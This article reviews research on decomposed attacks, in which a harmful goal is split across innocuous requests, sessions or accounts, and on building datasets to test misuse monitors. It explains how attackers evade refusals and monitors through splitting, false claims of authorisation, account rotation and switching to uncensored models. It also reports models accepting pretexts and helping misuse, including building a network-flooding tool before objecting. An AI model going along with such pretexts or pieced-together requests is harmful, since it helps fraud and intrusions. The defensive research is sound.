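# Building realistic datasets of decomposed attacks to test AI misuse detectors

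## What a decomposed attack is and what a test dataset must contain

A decomposed attack on an AI service is an attempt to reach a harmful goal through several requests, none of which looks harmful alone. These services give access to large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and AI agents that can also browse the web, run code and send email. Operators train the model to refuse harmful requests, and they run detectors (called "monitors" in much of the literature), which are separate programs that read the traffic and flag or block apparent misuse. Both defenses mostly work on one request or one conversation at a time, so an attacker who splits a goal across enough requests or conversations may get past both. To measure how often a detector catches these attackers, researchers need request histories in which a few users are attackers, most are not, and each user is labeled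 as one or the other.

Four units recur in that data. A request is one message that a user sends to the model. A session is one conversation or one agent run. Unless stated otherwise, the model has no access to earlier sessions. An account is the identity, usually a user ID, that the service records sessions under. A person can have several accounts or share one with other people. A trace is a dataset's ordered record, for one attacker or user, of requests, replies and tool calls (actions an agent takes through other software). It may cover one session or hundreds.

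### The job-application scheme

OpenAI's February 2025 threat report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, describes ChatGPT accounts whose operators were apparently trying to get remote jobs under false identities. They used the model to write résumés and cover letters for invented applicants, create personas who could act as references, and answer questions during interviews. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) presents the case as a decomposed attack. The attacker splits a harmful goal, getting a remote job under a fake identity, into sub-requests, such as requests for a cover letter or an answer to an interview question, that honest applicants also make all the time.

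The retelling simplifies the original case. OpenAI does not claim that the operators split the work to avoid refusals, and a job application has several parts anyway. Not all the requests were innocent, since the operators also asked for cover stories to explain why a new employee avoided video calls or logged in from an unauthorised country. From here on, the example refers to the simplified version, in which every sub-request is as harmless as one for a cover letter.

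Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, put the definition formally. For a harmful goal $h$ and sub-requests $q_1, \dots, q_k$,

$$\bigcup_i q_i \models h \quad \text{and} \quad q_i \not\models h \ \text{ for every } i,$$

where $\models$ means "accomplishes". The sub-requests together achieve the goal and no single one does. That is a weaker condition than innocence. A cover story about a forbidden login wins nobody a job, so it satisfies the formula, yet most reviewers would find the request odd. Whoever builds a dataset therefore has two things to verify about each split: that the parts still add up to the goal (a composition check), and that each part passes as harmless.

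### Why one request cannot settle the matter

A stateless detector scores each request or session on its own. Suppose a fraudster and an honest applicant paste in the same job advert and ask for a cover letter in the same words. The detector gives both requests the same score, so any threshold flags both people or neither. A larger or better-trained detector would not help, because nothing in the text distinguishes the two people.

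A stateful detector scores a request in the light of earlier requests, sessions or accounts. Over a month the fraudster's history might contain cover letters for six applicants with six names, followed by interview answers for two of them. That is much better evidence than one letter, though a careers adviser could leave a similar history. (An innocent trace built to resemble an attack is a benign look-alike, and a test without any is too easy.) State rules out some innocent explanations. How many depends on what the detector keeps, and the designs differ a good deal:

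- In their 2025 benchmark, Brown and colleagues keep up to 30 requests per user, the ones that a request-level classifier scored as most harmful, and have a language model read them together and label the user.
- Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, ignore what users say they want and record what they have obtained. Each session becomes a row of yes/no entries against a list of capabilities written by experts, such as "email-sending code". The entries accumulate per user ID, and the system flags a user who has collected a set fraction of the components of some known attack.
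- Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, look across accounts. Their system groups similar sessions from all users as they arrive, and when a group has gathered enough mildly suspicious entries, a language model reads the worst of them side by side.

### One conversation, several sessions, several accounts

A decomposed attack is different from a multi-turn jailbreak, though the two are easy to confuse. A jailbreak tries to make a model produce output that it was trained to refuse, and a multi-turn jailbreak works towards that output over several messages in one conversation. If it succeeds, the forbidden text is in the transcript, where a detector that reads the whole conversation can find it. The job applicant never needs any forbidden text, because each reply is acceptable and only the way somebody uses the replies together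 is unacceptable.

The literature also uses "decomposition attack" both when all the sub-requests share one context and when they are split across sessions or accounts. They share one context in *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*, which introduced DecomposedHarm, a dataset of 4,634 tasks, and in Pramod and colleagues' work. In Isak and Dressman's work, each sub-request goes to a fresh session under one user ID, and in Brown and colleagues' 2026 paper, the sub-requests go to different accounts.

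Detectors do much better when all the pieces of an attack appear in one context than when they are spread across accounts. For attacks split within one context, *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* reports that a lightweight, carefully prompted monitor reached a 93% defence success rate, and calls the problem "surprisingly easy". In May 2026 Brown and colleagues tested one monitor (the small OpenAI model gpt-4.1-mini) on both kinds of attack, using difficult hacking exercises as a stand-in for real misuse. When set to raise a modest number of false alarms, the monitor caught nearly every attack that stayed inside one context and about 20% of those spread across accounts. The program behind the spread-out attacks also disguised each piece as ordinary engineering work, so the use of separate accounts may not explain the whole gap.

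Separating the sub-requests also affects the model's own refusals. Isak and Dressman tested two harmful goals in 1,080 runs on nine models, changing only how the same sub-requests were delivered. A run counted as a success if the combined output included half of the required components. The average success rate was 18.7% when all the sub-requests were in one prompt, 26% when they were spread over several turns of one conversation, and 37.4% when each went to a new session. Splitting made no meaningful difference for two of the models, gemini-2.5-pro and gpt-5.4.

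A stateful detector's ability to use a history depends on linkability, which is how well the service can tell that two requests come from the same person or group. Isak and Dressman assume an attacker who stays on one user ID. The 2025 benchmark makes a similar assumption, which Brown and colleagues defend because rotating accounts takes money and effort and may itself look anomalous. The assumption is fair for a lone amateur but fits the job scheme less well, since OpenAI banned dozens of accounts in connection with it. OpenAI's *Deceptive Employment Scheme* (2025), a June follow-up on similar campaigns, distinguishes core operators, who tried to automate the résumés, from probable contractors, who worked through the applications. A detector tied to single accounts could end up with only one contractor's cover letters.

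### Where the idea came from

Two papers from the summer of 2024 tested this idea experimentally. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) credit Glukhov and others (2023) with the argument that no refusal mechanism can guarantee safety, because some malicious tasks are combinations of benign ones. Their attacker gives the hard but benign part of a task to a strong model that refuses harmful requests, and the easy but malicious part to a weak model that does not. On a task of writing code with a deliberate security flaw, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together succeeded 43% of the time, against roughly 3% or less for either alone, with GPT-4 as the judge.

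When the attacker finishes the malicious part on a private model, the operator of the strong model has a record of only the innocent part. A realistic trace in a dataset may therefore not include the moment when the harm happens.

A month later, *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han et al., 2024) introduced the name "Decomposition Attacks" for an automated version in which one model writes innocuous sub-questions, puts them to a second model and assembles the answers. The paper measures harm over the whole set of answers. For a hazardous multiple-choice question, the leaked information is $p_1 \log(p_1/p_0)$, where $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the probabilities that the attacker's model assigns to the correct answer before and after the attack. A rise from 0.1 to 0.9 scores about 2 (in natural logarithms), while a rise from 0.001 to 0.009 scores about 0.02, although both are ninefold. Jailbreak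 evaluations of the time checked whether a single output was permissible, so they would have passed every answer in a successful decomposed attack.

### What the dataset has to hold

A dataset for testing a stateful detector needs five parts.

- Harmful goals, or seeds, from which the builder generates traces. In the running example the seed is "get a remote job under a false identity". *FragBench* (2026) takes its seeds from 24 published reports of real cyber incidents.
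- Sub-requests for each goal. The harmful tasks that Pramod and colleagues took over from DecomposedHarm have between three and thirteen each, with a median of seven.
- Labels. At the least these mark which traces are attacks. Finer labels mark which requests belong to the attack and the point at which the goal comes within reach, because an alarm after the fraudster has signed the contract is of limited use.
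- Benign traffic: honest applicants, careers advisers, and a great many people asking about something else. In the benchmark of *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026), about 1,000 of some 1,100 sessions carry no attack at all. Brown and colleagues' 2026 streams go up to 100 benign conversations for every harmful one.
- An assignment of every request to an account and a time. The cover letter comes weeks before the interview answers, perhaps from a different account, with other people's requests in between.

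Datasets made of single conversations preserve the order of messages but don't identify accounts. They can still be used to test a stateless detector, but not to test whether a detector would connect a session on Monday with a related one on Friday.

Outsiders construct this data because they can seldom get records of real attacks. AI companies keep their users' request logs private and publish only narrative accounts of misuse. OpenAI's account of the job scheme lists the kinds of content the operators generated, but it omits the sequence of request texts, the timestamps and the number of requests per account. There are also few confirmed cases. In one of OpenAI's threat updates, Ben Nimmo counts just over 40 networks disrupted and reported since February 2024, including influence operations and scams that involved no deliberate splitting. Even OpenAI's own logs would be incomplete as ground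 truth, since the company says it could see only a small portion of the job scheme's activity.

### How to score a detector

In a dataset with 10 attackers and 1,000 honest users, a detector might flag 8 of the attackers and 20 of the honest users.

- Recall is the share of attackers that the detector flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of honest users that it flags, here 20 of 1,000, or 2%.
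- Precision is the share of flagged users who really are attackers, here 8 of 28, or about 29%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, $2PR/(P+R)$, here about 0.42.
- AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen attacker gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest user. If two attackers score 0.9 and 0.4 and three honest users score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the attacker ranks higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.83; guessing gives 0.5.

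Precision and F1 change with the share of attackers in the data (prevalence), even when the detector stays the same. Pramod and colleagues therefore report recall instead of F1, with the false-positive rate held below 10%.

In their 2025 benchmark, Brown and colleagues split two sets of questions into sub-requests, one set that frontier models refuse and one that they answer. Judging one sub-request at a time, Llama-Guard-3-8B, a safety classifier from Meta, told the two sets apart with an AUC of 0.60, compared with 0.71 for jailbreak prompts. Training on examples of the same attacks raised the AUC to 0.76 for sub-requests and 0.89 for jailbreak prompts. The AUC of the larger Llama-3-70B rose from 0.71 to 0.86 when it was given the stored history of a simulated user. Since 0.76 is well above chance, the sub-requests in this experiment carried some signal, either from the harmful goal or from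 some other difference between the two sets of questions. The paper refers to the "impossibility" of detecting misuse from individual prompts, which is right when the harmful and benign requests are identical.

The unit used for each score also matters. In the 2026 paper, Brown and colleagues count an attack as caught if the monitor blocks any one of its harmful requests, but they compute the false-positive rate per benign conversation, which makes the detector look somewhat better. At a false-positive rate of 5% per conversation, an honest user with 20 conversations would have a 64% chance of at least one wrongful refusal if the errors were independent. They probably aren't, because the same few users tend to write the odd-looking requests, and those users would have an even higher chance.

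## What is known about split misuse by real attackers

Real attackers split harmful work across sessions and accounts. The evidence comes from chat logs that security researchers recovered from attackers' machines and from AI companies' reports on accounts they banned. As of October 2026, no one seems to have published such an attacker's complete request history with times and account numbers. Dataset builders therefore have to infer what a realistic trace looks like from case descriptions and a few counts.

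### Where the evidence comes from

Applications such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini save a log of the user's prompts on their computer. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (4 August 2026) reported that some hackers had accidentally exposed their logs online. Talos, the threat research group of the network company Cisco, collected them. Its *Keep going bro, you've got this* describes about ten cases with short extracts. Talos calls its collection significant but doesn't give its size. Outsiders can't count the requests in a case or check a description against the log.

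VPN Central's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation* reports a separate case in which OpenAnalysis recovered more than 1,000 agent sessions from a single compromised server. In those sessions, the attacker made real break-ins look like authorised security tests.

*What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (Anthropic, 2026) has the largest count among the AI companies' own summaries. It covers 832 Claude accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic summarized each account's activity, extracted the attack techniques from the summary, and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hackers' methods. This gave 13,873 actions across 482 techniques, or about 17 actions per account.

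Each action in this count is something a summary mentions, and it may represent one prompt or a hundred. The totals don't show the order of the requests, their wording, or any innocent work on the same account. Anthropic also questions whether the range of techniques an actor uses is a good guide to the risk they pose, so adding techniques to a constructed attack doesn't necessarily make it resemble a more dangerous attacker's work.

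Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, contains narrative case studies, with occasional numbers, of operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one case, the unauthorised copying of a model's abilities, involved Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models. Those models have stricter safeguards, so attackers may behave differently against them.

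### How attackers split their work

The clearest published case is an Iranian operator who built malware and phishing pages aimed at people inside Iran. According to Anthropic, the operator used free accounts in 16 single-user organisations and split the projects into individually benign web-development requests. Claude refused nine out of ten of the openly malicious requests. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards worked less well once the operator fragmented the work and moved it to later, smaller sessions. It gives no refusal rate for the fragments, so readers cannot tell how much the splitting helped.

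A group in northern Yemen that was developing guided rockets and missiles ran several instances of Claude at once, with one writing code, one doing research and one reviewing the code. The group hid which product the software was for and divided the work so that no single session revealed the full intent. The safeguards blocked many of the group's requests but not all.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign called GTG-1002, detected in mid-September 2025, whose operators broke intrusions into small tasks that looked innocent. The law firm summary Paul, Weiss' *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large-scale AI-orchestrated cyberattack* attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group and lists about 30 targets. Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the work independently. In a trace of this kind of attack,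 a person writes only a small part, and the rest is tool calls and instructions that one program passes to another.

In a less automated example from OpenAI's October 2025 threat report, operators collected harmless building-block code across several conversations and a few accounts.

It isn't always clear whether attackers split their work to hide it. Cisco Talos examined Hephaestus, a hacking toolkit that divides an attack among more than a dozen narrowly specialised agents and 15 playbooks, with no agent given the whole objective. Talos considers this the toolkit's core evasion technique and found little or no sign that the models resisted. But software developers also divide agents by role for ordinary reasons. Anthropic's September report describes a Chinese-speaking group whose lead agent assigned reconnaissance tasks to many subagents in parallel, which saves time even when there is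 no monitoring to evade.

An attacker's motive for splitting a task should matter to anyone constructing attacks for a dataset, even though it makes no difference to a detector. An attacker who splits a task for convenience divides it where an engineer would and doesn't check that every piece looks harmless.

Real traces also contain giveaways. One Russian procurement manager used Claude to buy goods with both civilian and military uses, and Anthropic remarks that each request, such as a supplier lookup or a request for a quote, seemed mundane. But the same person had Claude write briefings to a director that openly described the purchasing route as a way around European trade controls. A stateless detector could have caught this decomposed attack from the right briefing alone.

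### Pretexts, and what happens after a refusal

Cisco Talos found little sophisticated evasion of any kind. Users usually just claimed to have permission, saying that they owned the server or were taking part in a capture-the-flag contest (a hacking exercise) or a bug bounty (a scheme that pays outsiders for finding flaws). Models often accepted these claims without proof. One model stopped objecting after the operator of a bulk-mail system claimed that the recipients were old customers of his own site, and the model even supplied an innocent explanation for file names that suggested otherwise.

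Google Cloud describes a related tactic, in which users give its Gemini models an invented scenario. A hacking group that Google tracks as UNC2814 told Gemini to act as a senior security auditor, and used this scenario to look for flaws in devices such as routers.

A pretext is useful only if the request looks bad without one, so these attackers would have had little need for pretexts if they had split their goals as finely as the definition requires. Much of the recovered material is therefore better described as partly split misuse, in which some requests are harmless and others are risky but come with a pretext.

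Honest security testers also claim to be authorised, and even with a full log it may not be possible to tell who is honest. Talos recovered 64 sessions from a Portuguese-speaking tester whose work included a report attributed to a security company, test spreadsheets and a staging site, which suggest a legitimate job. But the tester also acknowledged that a shared server did not belong to the target, and later tried passwords on it anyway. A dataset that includes claims of authorisation only in its attack traces would make it much easier to tell attackers from honest testers than it was for Talos.

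Some attackers switch to another model when one refuses. One Spanish-speaking operator spent a long time trying to persuade a model to probe Telegram apps, then moved to an uncensored model that did the work quickly. Anthropic describes a platform for virologists in countries where Anthropic offers no service, which automatically sent the prompts Claude would refuse to a competitor's model. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm. In both cases, as in Jones and colleagues' 2024 experiment, the decisive step would be missing from the first provider's log.

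Refusals can also come too late to prevent misuse. In another of the recovered logs, a user with little programming knowledge asked for a tool to stress-test a home network, and the model built it. The user was preparing to flood other people's servers with traffic from nearly 2,000 Android TVs that he already seemed to control. The model objected repeatedly once the real use became clear, but by then he had the basic tool. If a dataset marked the attack as starting at the model's first objection, a detector could get credit for an alarm raised after the user already had that tool.

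### Accounts, duration and volume

A dataset builder has to decide how many accounts each attacker uses, how long the attack lasts and how many requests it takes. Few case descriptions give more than one of these numbers.

| Case | Source | Accounts | Time span | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware aimed at people in Iran | Anthropic | 16 | not reported | not reported |
| Software for a military drone swarm | Anthropic | 9 | from mid-May 2026, end not reported | not reported |
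| Fake news for rural Bangladesh | Anthropic | 29 | not reported | at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories |
| Break-ins at European political organisations | Anthropic | stolen credentials, number not reported | about a month | not reported |
| Bird-flu research from an unsupported region | Anthropic | not reported | several weeks | thousands of messages |
| Portuguese-speaking security tester | Cisco Talos | not reported | not reported | 64 sessions, over 500 shell commands |
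| Unauthorised viewing of surveillance cameras | Cisco Talos | not reported | not reported | 2 sessions, over 4,200 tool actions |
| Bulk-mail operation | Cisco Talos | not reported | not reported | 5 sessions |

The number of sessions is a poor measure of the amount of work. The security tester averaged about 8 shell commands per session, while the camera case averaged about 2,100 tool actions, most of them also shell commands. A dataset with sessions of similar length leaves out most of this range.

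The man behind the Bangladeshi fake news rotated through 29 accounts to get around usage limits and detection, but he did not split up his goal. His program asked for fixed batches of 15 headlines, 3 stories and 15 image prompts, so he produced at least 100 batches, or three to four per account if he spread them evenly. Every batch was a request for invented news, so a detector could have judged any one of them alone. His case belongs in a test of account linking more than in a test of decomposed attacks.

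The drone team is a better model for an attacker hidden among ordinary users. Anthropic identified nine accounts, eight of which did only ordinary freelance work. The team created the accounts between late 2025 and early 2026 and began the drone project in mid-May, so flagging new accounts would not have caught the project. It is also unclear how to score a detector that flags the other eight accounts, since they belong to the same group but contain no weapons work.

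Some accounts carry requests from several people at once. In the break-ins at European political organisations, a French-speaking hacktivist worked entirely through stolen API keys (the credentials that let a program use a model) and rotated among them, so his requests were mixed with those of the keys' owners. Another account in the September report belonged to a reseller, who used it to relay requests from more than a dozen unrelated customers. That account exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. The item that concerned Anthropic was a grant application for research on the virus family that includes smallpox, and it took one customer about an hour.

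Some attackers use larger pools of accounts. Anthropic says the Chinese company Alibaba used thousands of fraudulent accounts in a campaign to copy Claude's reasoning. Some of those accounts also carried requests from two other companies, DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

Isak and Dressman assume that an attacker stays on one user ID, which fits the procurement manager but not the hacktivist or the relay's customers.

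Neither Talos nor Anthropic's September report gives the number of sub-requests per goal, the time between them, or how an attacker divided them among accounts. Dataset builders need these details most when placing a split attack in a stream of traffic, and for now they have to guess them.

### Memory, mistakes and innocent work

Many attackers' sessions were linked, though test datasets often treat sessions as independent. Cisco Talos describes a fraudster who saved a claim of authorisation in the model's persistent memory, so that it applied to every later session without further argument. The Chinese-speaking group that used parallel subagents saved target lists, stolen credentials and standing instructions between sessions. Reusing saved text probably makes an attacker easier to catch, at least where the service can read it, because the same lines recur and sometimes state the purpose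 outright. A dataset of unrelated, fresh sessions would be harder for a detector than real attacks in this respect.

The logs also show many failures. In the bulk-mail case, the system that proves an email's origin was broken for the whole recorded period, and in a substantial share of the sessions the model was repairing problems caused by its own earlier changes. The security tester's program tried about 1.9 million passwords without a successful login. The group in Yemen test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and its members returned to Claude within hours to ask what had gone wrong.

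Neither organisation quantifies such episodes as an error rate or a number of retries per task. Still, a constructed trace is clearly unrealistic if every sub-request appears once and works the first time. Retries could help a detector by giving it more requests to read, or they could hide the few telling requests among many routine debugging ones.

The share of innocent requests in an attacker's own history is also unknown. The closest figure is that eight of the drone team's nine accounts were ordinary, but this counts accounts rather than requests and comes from a single case. The logs do show how innocent and malicious requests can get mixed. In *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, which appears to describe the OpenAnalysis case, a software developer had used a copy of Claude for months to design websites and for other harmless projects. On 2 February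 2026 an intruder compromised the machine. The log then held both people's work, so a single label for the whole log would be wrong about one of them.

In another case, the innocent work was the attacker's own. A Kenyan operator described in Anthropic's report used the same template to advertise shops as to write batches of 50 political posts meant to look spontaneous. Such commercial work closely resembles the misuse, though not all of it was innocent, since the advertisements were also written to look like ordinary people's posts. A dataset builder who dilutes an attacker's history with random questions about recipes and homework would miss this resemblance.

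### Who gets into the record

An attacker appears in a company's report only if the company noticed the account, learned enough about it and chose to write about it. Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks* quotes Anthropic's explanation that the 832 accounts are only those of its bans with enough detail for a thorough assessment. This selection favours accounts with a lot of recognisable hacking. Anthropic was also selective about the September cases, which it says "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it has found.

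For split misuse, the first step, being noticed, probably distorts the picture of attackers the most. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 attackers split their work, and half of them slip at some point and send an openly harmful request. If a company catches 50% of those who slip and 2% of those who don't, it catches 250 of the first group and 10 of the second. About 96% of the attackers in its files would have slipped, compared with 50% of all 1,000.

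A builder who copies those files will put a slip into 96% of the attack traces. A detector with the company's abilities would have 48% recall on that data, compared with 26% on the real attackers. The job scheme poses the same problem, because a request for a cover story about an unauthorised login could attract attention, while operators who asked only for cover letters might never appear in a threat report. Datasets seeded from published incidents, such as *FragBench*, inherit this bias to the extent that their generated traces keep the slips.

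Anthropic then summarises the case itself. It decides which requests to mention, how to describe the actor's intent and how well its own safeguards worked, and it has a stake in those conclusions. It does report failures, including surveillance work that Claude helped with over many sessions without any intervention. But outsiders cannot tell whether another analyst would have drawn the same conclusions from the same logs.

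The Talos logs are valuable mainly because no AI company had to detect the users first, so the collection can include misuse that every provider missed. It over-represents careless people, who left their logs exposed, and people whose tools store logs on a computer. Even so, Talos and Anthropic both found attackers who split work across sessions and attackers who posed as authorised testers. This is good evidence that attackers use both tactics but weak evidence of how often, and neither source gives the share of attackers who split their work. Both collections miss attackers who split work carefully, avoid slips and keep their logs private.

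Published reports also describe few accounts that looked suspicious but turned out to be innocent, although these would make ideal benign look-alikes. Talos describes one apparently legitimate bug hunter who produced more than 40 findings with a model's help, and mentions several others like him. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but Anthropic describes only the ones that worried it.

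## Choosing the harmful goals

Many harmful goals give an attacker no reason to split the task into smaller requests. If a small model on a laptop can do the job, the attacker can use that and leave no record with any AI service. If the service's own model will do the job when asked outright, the attacker can simply ask. If no model can do it, there is no attack to detect. Brown and colleagues' 2025 benchmark, Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses (BSD), excludes goals that fit any of these three cases. Other dataset builders take their goals from incident reports or older collections of harmful tasks.

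### When splitting pays

BSD's attacker has the same two kinds of model as the one in Jones and colleagues' 2024 experiment, a weak model without safeguards and a strong one with them. A goal qualifies for the dataset if:

- the weak model cannot achieve it, which for multiple-choice questions means that it does no better than guessing;
- the strong guarded model refuses it when asked directly;
- a strong model that doesn't refuse can achieve it.

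The benefit to the attacker is the misuse uplift. For a set of tasks $T$,

$$\Delta(T) = r_{\text{attack}}(T) - r_{\text{weak}}(T),$$

where $r_{\text{attack}}$ is the share of tasks the attacker completes with the strong model's help and $r_{\text{weak}}$ is the share the weak model completes alone.

In one BSD experiment, Llama-3.1-405B, a model that anyone can download, answered 34% of the biology questions correctly by itself. When the attacker used Llama to split each question into six sub-requests, sent those to GPT-5, and had Llama combine the replies, the score rose to 71%. This is an uplift of 37 percentage points, or 18 to 19 more correct answers out of 50. Qwen3-235B scored 73% both alone and when used with GPT-5 in the same way, so its uplift was zero.

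These two results aren't quite comparable. Brown and colleagues note that Llama's 34% is low partly because the model refused some questions, whereas $r_{\text{weak}}$ is meant for a model that never refuses. An attacker can remove an open model's refusals with modest extra training, which would probably close some of the 37-point gap.

The refusal condition matters because splitting has a cost. BSD's starting material is WMDP, a public multiple-choice benchmark of knowledge relevant to weapons and hacking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of its questions without refusing. On such questions splitting gave lower accuracy than asking directly, so an attacker who split them would be making a mistake. (People also split work for convenience, as some of the hacking toolkits do, and a rule based on refusals would miss those goals.)

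The job-application scheme fits these conditions badly. A model would probably refuse to help somebody get hired under a false identity, but the goal fails the first condition because a small open model can write a passable cover letter. A commercial service mostly gives the fraudster speed and volume, which BSD doesn't measure because it scores only whether an answer is correct. A dataset that applied the three conditions strictly would concentrate on goals that need expert knowledge and leave out most of the fraud, spam and propaganda that fill the AI companies' threat reports.

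### From 4,800 candidates to 50 questions

GPT-4.1 wrote the candidate questions by making WMDP questions more dangerous while keeping their topics. Brown and colleagues then applied three filters, one for each condition.

| Step | Models used | Questions left |
|---|---|---|
| Write candidates | GPT-4.1 | 4,800 |
| Keep those on which strong models agree about the answer | GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 | 4,042 |
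| Keep those that guarded models refuse | Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet | 1,227 |
| Keep those that weak models get wrong in at least 4 of 5 runs | Qwen2.5-7B, Mixtral-8x22B | 50 |

The paper's appendix gives a different starting count, with three rounds of 3,000, 2,000 and 2,500 candidates. These rounds yielded 15, 26 and 16 questions, from which the seven most similar were then removed. The second round produced the most, perhaps because it targeted ten topics that the first had missed. On either count, about 1% of the candidates or fewer were kept.

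The last filter removed 96% of the questions that the Claude models had refused. Luck explains only part of this, because blind guessing among four options gets two or more right in five runs about 37% of the time. So the small models could often answer questions that the guarded models refused, and a refusal is weak evidence that a goal is difficult. A builder who selected goals by refusal alone would include many that an attacker could achieve without the service.

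To check that the surviving questions were difficult because they required more ability, Brown and colleagues gave biology questions from WMDP and two other benchmarks to ten models that rarely refuse. They combined each model's results into one ability score using the first principal component (the weighted combination that captures the most variation between models). Scores on BSD had a rank correlation of 0.94 with this ability score, where 1 means that both measures put the models in the same order. The correlation for WMDP's own biology questions was 0.11.

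The 0.94 is partly a result of the selection, since the filters keep questions that strong models agree on and weak models fail. But the 0.94 is still good evidence that the questions aren't just confusingly worded.

### What direct and split questioning achieved

The table gives the percentage of the 50 biology questions that attackers got right using each of three target models. Every attack could make at most twelve calls to the target per question. For the split attacks, Qwen2.5-7B wrote the sub-requests and combined the answers. For the last column, Brown and colleagues first trained the splitting model on harmless examples and increased the number of sub-requests.

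| Target | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Split | Split, improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 46.7 | 41.6 | 46.0 |
| GPT-5 | 1.3 | 18.7 | 45.3 | 50.6 |
| o3-mini | 77.7 | 86.1 | 82.0 | 81.2 |

Splitting worked far better than any jailbreak on GPT-5 and about as well as the best jailbreak on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while o3-mini answered most of the questions anyway. Small differences in score mean little, because a score near 50% on 50 questions has a standard error of about 7 points from the choice of questions alone.

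GPT-5 added roughly 20 to 25 points over the weak model, Qwen2.5-7B, which is the right baseline. Qwen2.5-7B was close to guessing on its own and scored about 30% when it also answered its own sub-requests. The rise from 1.3% to 50.6% overstates the uplift because the first column is the strong model's own score. That score falls below the 25% expected from guessing because refusals count as failures.

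GPT-5 answered only 48.3% of the sub-requests, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 42%, so many of them must have looked suspicious on their own. A trace that contains such sub-requests is only a partly decomposed attack. BSD also has 15 cybersecurity questions. The uplift was smaller on these, partly because the models refused fewer of them.

### Multiple-choice questions and their answer keys

A multiple-choice question is a poor substitute for a harmful project. The attacker in BSD only has to pick one of four answers, can rule out wrong ones, and would get about a quarter of the questions right by guessing. Someone developing malware has no list of options, and one wrong step can ruin everything after it. BSD's success rates could therefore overstate how well splitting up a real project would work. They could also understate it, because a real attacker can test partial results and ask follow-up questions.

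The format also affects the traces. In one of the paper's examples, each sub-request is about a different answer option, a pattern no real attacker would leave. A BSD attack also has at most a dozen or so questions, while some of the operations that Anthropic and Cisco Talos described involved thousands of messages or tool actions.

The answer key counts an answer as correct if GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 all chose it, and nobody with expert knowledge wrote it. Brown and colleagues call this agreement a proxy for correctness and cite earlier work that used it in the same way. But models can make the same mistake, and GPT-4.1 also wrote the questions.

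The difficulty filter makes the problem of wrong answer keys worse. If the three strong models agree on a wrong answer, the key is wrong, and a weak model that picks the right answer gets marked wrong, which makes the question look difficult. Suppose 25 of the 1,227 refused questions had a wrong key, and the weak models disagreed with the key on 10 of them often enough to pass the filter. Those 10 would make up a fifth of the final 50, though only 2% of the pool had wrong keys.

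The 0.94 correlation is some evidence against a problem on that scale, since wrong keys would usually penalise the models that know more biology. It can't exclude errors that all the strong models share. Few outsiders can check, because Brown and colleagues commit to releasing the questions only under controlled access. (Given the subject, that seems right.)

Qwen3-235B matched the key only 73% of the time, which is odd because a Qwen3 model helped to set it. The filter may have used a different version, or the model's answers may change from run to run. If the answers do change, agreement among three models on a single pass is a less reliable standard than it sounds.

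### Goals from incident reports

*FragBench* bases its 24 campaigns on reported attacks. Seven come from Google's threat reports, five from Microsoft's, four from Anthropic's and three from OpenAI's. Two come from the security research teams SentinelLABS and Unit 42, and the remaining three from public incident reports and a generic hacking technique. For each campaign, one author wrote a seed prompt that asks a model to carry out the attack, and a second author compared it with the source report. They also tried using a language model to turn whole reports into seeds, but found this too unreliable.

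The job scheme is in the set twice, once from Anthropic's account of North Korean IT workers and once from Microsoft's. Incident reports add goals that BSD's difficulty filter would exclude, and there is evidence that somebody wanted to achieve them.

The evidence that attackers used a language model is uneven, as *FragBench*'s own coding shows:

- In 13 campaigns there is direct evidence, either from an AI company's records or from deployed malware that calls a model.
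- In 5, a company inferred the use of a model, or researchers found it only in malware that nobody has seen deployed.
- In 6, it is unconfirmed.

None of the last six describes a particular attacker using a model. Two are break-ins at Canadian companies, the pharmacy chain London Drugs and the utility Nova Scotia Power, with no reported use of a model. Two are industry-wide statistics on phishing and deepfake fraud. One is a market for uncensored models, and one is the generic technique of mapping the accounts on a company's network.

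Including break-ins where nobody has claimed that an AI model was used is defensible. The builders treat these cases as stress tests, and a criminal who worked by hand in 2024 may well use a model next time. But the builders then have to imagine which parts of the work the criminal would give to a model and what the requests would be.

Even the 13 confirmed cases are evidence that attackers used models, but not necessarily that they split their attacks into smaller tasks. The PROMPTSTEAL malware, which Google reported in November 2025, queried a model itself during the attack, so the model's host would receive automated calls from a program rather than a series of small tasks from one person. *FragBench* also includes only the parts of each campaign that its builders could easily describe to a single agent, so work that people did by hand or through several agents may be missing.

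Incident reports also cover only past attacks. What attackers tried in 2025 depended on what models could do then, and more capable models may make goals practical that appear in no report. BSD's method can produce goals that nobody has attempted yet, but there is no evidence that anyone would attempt them.

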